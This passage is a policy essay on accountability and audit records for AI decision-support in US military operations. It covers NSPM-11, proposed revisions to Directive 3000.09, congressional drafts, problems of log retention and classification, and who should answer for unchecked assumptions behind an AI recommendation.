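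### What changed in 2026

The Pentagon's 2026 AI strategy calls for an "AI-first" force that redesigns its workflows around current AI, according to Military Times. The department also received an order to make vendors accept "any lawful use" of their models. Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reports that the order implied the department would reassess earlier restraints.

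On 5 June President Trump signed National Security Presidential Memorandum 11 (NSPM-11), which gave the Pentagon 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and required it to review the directive every year. *Defining Autonomy*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that the update should treat the whole "kill chain", the sequence of steps that leads to a strike, as a weapon system. That could bring the software at each step under the directive. In a letter to Defense Secretary Hegseth, US Senator Gallego (2026) worried that a rapid rewrite might shorten testing or limit commanders' judgement.

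The 90 days ended on 3 September, and no revised directive appears to be public yet. Outsiders may not learn much even from a revised version. According to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026), the department has disclosed little about how it has applied the directive to particular weapons.

NSPM-11 makes commanders accountable for AI, but not for the assumptions behind its recommendations. Small Wars Journal (2026) summarises it as making commanders at every level personally accountable for ensuring that AI does not censor speech, embed ideological bias or enable unauthorised surveillance. Crowell & Moring's *National security memorandum aims to accelerate deployment of AI and streamline procurement*, a law firm's summary, describes the duty as keeping up with the rules on Americans' privacy and civil liberties. On either reading,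 the memorandum would make a division commander accountable for a system that spied on citizens without authority, but not for a recommendation based on week-old pictures of a bridge.

A Pentagon instruction in force since 8 September requires people who write software to record the AI models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test it, according to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*. Someone who uses AI to write part of a route planner must therefore record which model they used. The instruction places no such duty on the officer who uses the finished planner to send trucks over a bridge.

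Congress has considered going further. The House Armed Services Committee's draft of the 2027 defence bill would require the Pentagon to write guidelines for AI meant to "support, recommend, or materially influence" decisions on the use of force, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute called this a "big change". Retired general Bill Bender also favoured oversight, but thought the challenge would be to loosen the restrictions quickly enough as the technology improves. The guidelines would still not cover the division's decision about its water reserve, because a relief convoy involves no force.

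The Senate committee's draft would require systems to keep records of "target selection data and logic", according to the Arms Control Association, and would create a repository for failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. The draft would also have the Pentagon's operational test office check that systems work against opponents who adapt, though the Pentagon has proposed cutting that office's budget by two-thirds.

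Neither draft was law by mid-November. The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) reported that the two chambers still had to negotiate a common text and called the bill's future uncertain. Senator Tim Kaine expected Congress to settle it together with defence spending, according to Defense Daily's *Kaine*.

### What keeps an examiner out

Even a headquarters that keeps good records may delete them too soon. Suppose the battalion keeps its logs for 30 days, the brigade for 90 and the division for a year. After two months the division still has its recommendation and the brigade its plan, but the battalion has deleted the time of the flight. An investigator can trace the whole chain only until one level deletes its part. The first to do so will often be the lowest level, which has the least storage and holds the original observations. Inquiries can outlast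 such retention periods. More than six months after the Minab strike, the Pentagon had still not released its findings.

A division could reduce this risk by copying the few records behind a major decision when it makes that decision. It could also order every level to stop deleting records as soon as something goes wrong, but the order would not help if nobody noticed the mistake for a year. Such a delay is more likely with a wrongly chosen building than with a missing convoy.

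Armies also replace models in the middle of a campaign, often because the new one makes fewer mistakes. NSPM-11 restricts vendors' freedom to disable, degrade or materially modify systems, which should make unannounced changes rarer, but the government can still retire a model. An investigator can run the old model again only if the contract requires the vendor to keep it, along with the settings the army used.

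Contractors may also hold the logs, and they usually know much more than their customers about how a system works. Lindelauf and Meerveld, who both work on data science for the Dutch military, write in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* (2025) that companies often keep their methods closed for fear of losing a competitive advantage. They suggest that proprietary systems could stay closed to the market but be open to trusted government partners under strict contracts.

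They describe an assumption that such a partner might find. Some planning software uses a statistical method that assumes small changes in the inputs lead to small changes in the result. This is often reasonable, but a river that rises another ten centimetres may reach the deck of a bridge and push it off its piers. An examiner who knew the method could ask whether anyone had tested it near that point. Someone reading only a log of the software's inputs and outputs would probably not think to ask this.

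In February and March 2026 the Pentagon took what the Arms Control Association calls unprecedented coercive actions against Anthropic, which had rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons and for domestic mass surveillance. The Pentagon could use the same leverage to demand access for examiners, and the instruction on software development already requires approved AI services to let designated authorities audit their use.

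Someone would still have to examine the record, and Lindelauf and Meerveld stress that armies can't judge AI products without expertise of their own. The Pentagon's responsible-AI division received permission to hire ten people in 2023, but by February 2026 it had filled three of the posts, and GAO thought it unlikely to fill the rest. An examiner from within the Defense Department may also be reluctant to embarrass it. An inspector general or GAO would be more independent, but the contract would have to name them as examiners.

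Classification is a barrier even for a government examiner, who needs clearance for every source in the chain. If one input to the division's recommendation came from a secret intercept, staff may put everything into one restricted file, including a harmless flight log. Classifying each entry separately would let examiners without clearance for the intercept read the flight log. The allied partner unit's records are on its own country's network, and the division commander has no authority to demand them. The two countries could agree before the operation what each will hand over after an accident, and to whom. Agreement will probably be harder to reach after an accident, when either country may have something to hide.

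### The September hearing and the civilian-harm programme

On 16 September 2026, the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body of the House of Representatives, held a hearing on military AI. Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, urged policymakers to ask whether a system relies on statistical inference, how it fails in a particular environment, and whether anyone can audit its decisions afterwards. He warned that small changes in inputs can produce very different outputs, and that it can be difficult to reconstruct how a complex system reached a recommendation, according to Military Times.

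He is right that this can be difficult. But even if an investigator never learns why the image model gave the bridge a score of 0.9, they can still establish that nobody had confirmed the date of the images.

Other witnesses doubted that a record of human approval proves much. "The approval button alone does not demonstrate the control," said Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance. Amnesty International's Amanda Klasing warned that the faster pace makes it hard to determine whether any real human judgement took place before a strike. The time between a recommendation and its approval would be some evidence of whether it did. If an officer approved 60 targets in ten minutes, nobody could claim that each had received careful thought, but a long pause might only mean that the officer was doing something else.

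Klasing also proposed that the Pentagon's annual reports on civilian casualties should say whether AI was involved, which the law does not specifically require now. A simple yes or no would not be enough, since in the Minab case readers would learn nothing from a "yes" about the outdated database entry. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, went further and asked for data from operations and reviews after them, to find out whether AI-assisted systems identified the intended targets correctly. Without such reviews, the public has to rely on journalists and whistleblowers, who, according to Deborah Brown of Human Rights Watch, have often been the source of what is known.

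The Pentagon already had a programme that could have done some of this work. Its 2022 plan for reducing civilian harm included a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence for analysis and training, which federal law requires it to operate. In May 2026 the Pentagon's inspector general reviewed how the plan had been carried out and found that the programme had lost staff or had them reassigned, funding had ended for a platform that managed data on civilian harm, and a senior steering committee had stopped meeting. The loss of the platform may matter most for audits, because if a command can't match a report of civilian deaths to the record of a strike, nobody will know which log to examine.

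### Checkpoints, logs and named people

In *Losing the Loop*, Annett and Giordano (2026), both of the National Defense University, propose a model of command with mandatory human checkpoints at set escalation thresholds, transparent AI outputs and auditable decision logs. They sort systems into five levels of autonomy. Software that ranks options is at the second level, where they want people to question its assumptions and logic. They argue that AI removes delays that used to force people to pause and reflect.

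Their essay does not set the thresholds, which matter a great deal in a chain of command. The division would reach a checkpoint when it commits its only water reserve, but by then A1 is two levels down. The battalion would not reach one, because reporting on a bridge does not escalate anything. A checkpoint at division can still work if it requires someone to call the owner of every unconfirmed assumption that could reverse the decision. Without that requirement, it may only add a second approval.

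Rosen and Anderson-Samways propose extending Directive 3000.09 to decision support. The Pentagon would designate one accountable person in the chain of command for each engagement that involves AI-generated targets or recommendations to use lethal force. Operators would carefully review every AI-generated target at each stage of the process, and lawyers would review the systems themselves as a "means or method of warfare", the category that covers new weapons. Vendors would also have to declare the limits on how well their models can be interpreted.

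Reviewing 1,000 targets in a day at three stages, with ten minutes for each review, would take 500 hours of work, or about 21 people working around the clock. If a careful review takes an hour, it would take 125 people. The Pentagon could find that many reviewers, but it would have to train them before a war began. It could also strike fewer targets on the first day, which the proposal's supporters may prefer.

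### The commander or every level

According to one view, the commander who decides answers for everything. The Senate committee's draft leans toward this view, asking that commanders and operators be able to exercise "ultimate human responsibility" over the use of force. Annett and Giordano also want accountability to stay with human authority, and fear that responsibility will become diffuse as systems grow more autonomous. This rule places responsibility on the only person who had the power to wait, and investigators and the families of the dead know whom to ask. A commander who can't blame the software or the staff also has a strong reason to ask questions before signing.

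The alternative is to name someone at each level who answers for each assumption accepted there. The argument is that people should answer for what they could have checked. The division commander can't see the river, but the battalion's intelligence officer could have opened the flight log. Naming someone at each level also covers assumptions handed down from higher command. Feldstein pointed out at the hearing that when commanders decide in advance how much civilian harm is acceptable, the machine operates within limits that people have set. If a brigade commander answers for everything in a decision, the person at division who set those limits may escape notice.

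The two rules differ less than they first appear to.

| What happened | If the commander answers for everything | If each level answers for its own assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| The battalion marked A1 "never checked" and the division went ahead | Division commander | Division commander, who accepted the risk |
| The battalion marked A1 "checked" without looking | Division commander | Battalion intelligence officer |
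| Nobody wrote down that the road was open (A2) | Division commander | Nobody |
| The division set a risky weight in the brigade's route planner | Brigade commander, who chose the route | The officer at division who set it |

The third row is the best argument for keeping the commander responsible, because without that, no one would answer for an assumption that everyone missed. The second and fourth are the best arguments for also naming officers below and above the commander. An army could do both. The commander would answer for the decision, including whether it was reasonable to proceed with unchecked assumptions, and the named officers would answer for the honesty of their own entries. The directive already does something similar for weapons, because its duty of care applies to those who authorise, direct and operate them.

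### What the record does to the people who write it

Recording names can make people less honest. In the law of war, a superior's criminal responsibility for crimes by subordinates depends partly on what the superior knew or had reason to know. Sending bad information up the chain is not usually a crime, but a commander's career can likewise depend on what the commander knew. Once the division commander's screen shows that an assumption was "never checked", the commander can't later claim ignorance. Some commanders will therefore call the battalion to ask about it, and others will signal that they prefer shorter reports. A battalion officer who expects an investigator to read every entry may raise a doubt by telephone, which leaves no record, or not raise it at all.

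People can also use records to shift blame. The battalion could protect itself by listing 200 assumptions, most of them trivial, so that whatever goes wrong was on the list. The division could assign an assumption to a captain who has no means of checking it, and then blame the captain. Two rules would make this harder. Nobody should be assigned an assumption without the time and authority to check it, and a sender should have to mark the two or three assumptions that could reverse the decision. If the battalion then listed the date of the images at number 140 without marking it, it would have to explain why.

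The US Air Force encourages candour about aircraft accidents by running two separate investigations. A safety board looks for the cause to prevent another crash, and may promise witnesses that nobody will use their statements to discipline them. A second board establishes the facts for legal and public purposes, and makes no such promise. The Senate's repository of near misses could protect officers as the safety board protects witnesses, since few will report a mistake that harmed nobody if doing so can end their careers.

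Log entries made at the time of the decision are harder to protect, because both boards would need them. An army could still promise to punish anyone who falsely writes "checked", but not anyone who honestly writes "never checked". Officers would probably believe the promise only after someone had written "never checked" and kept their job when the plan failed.
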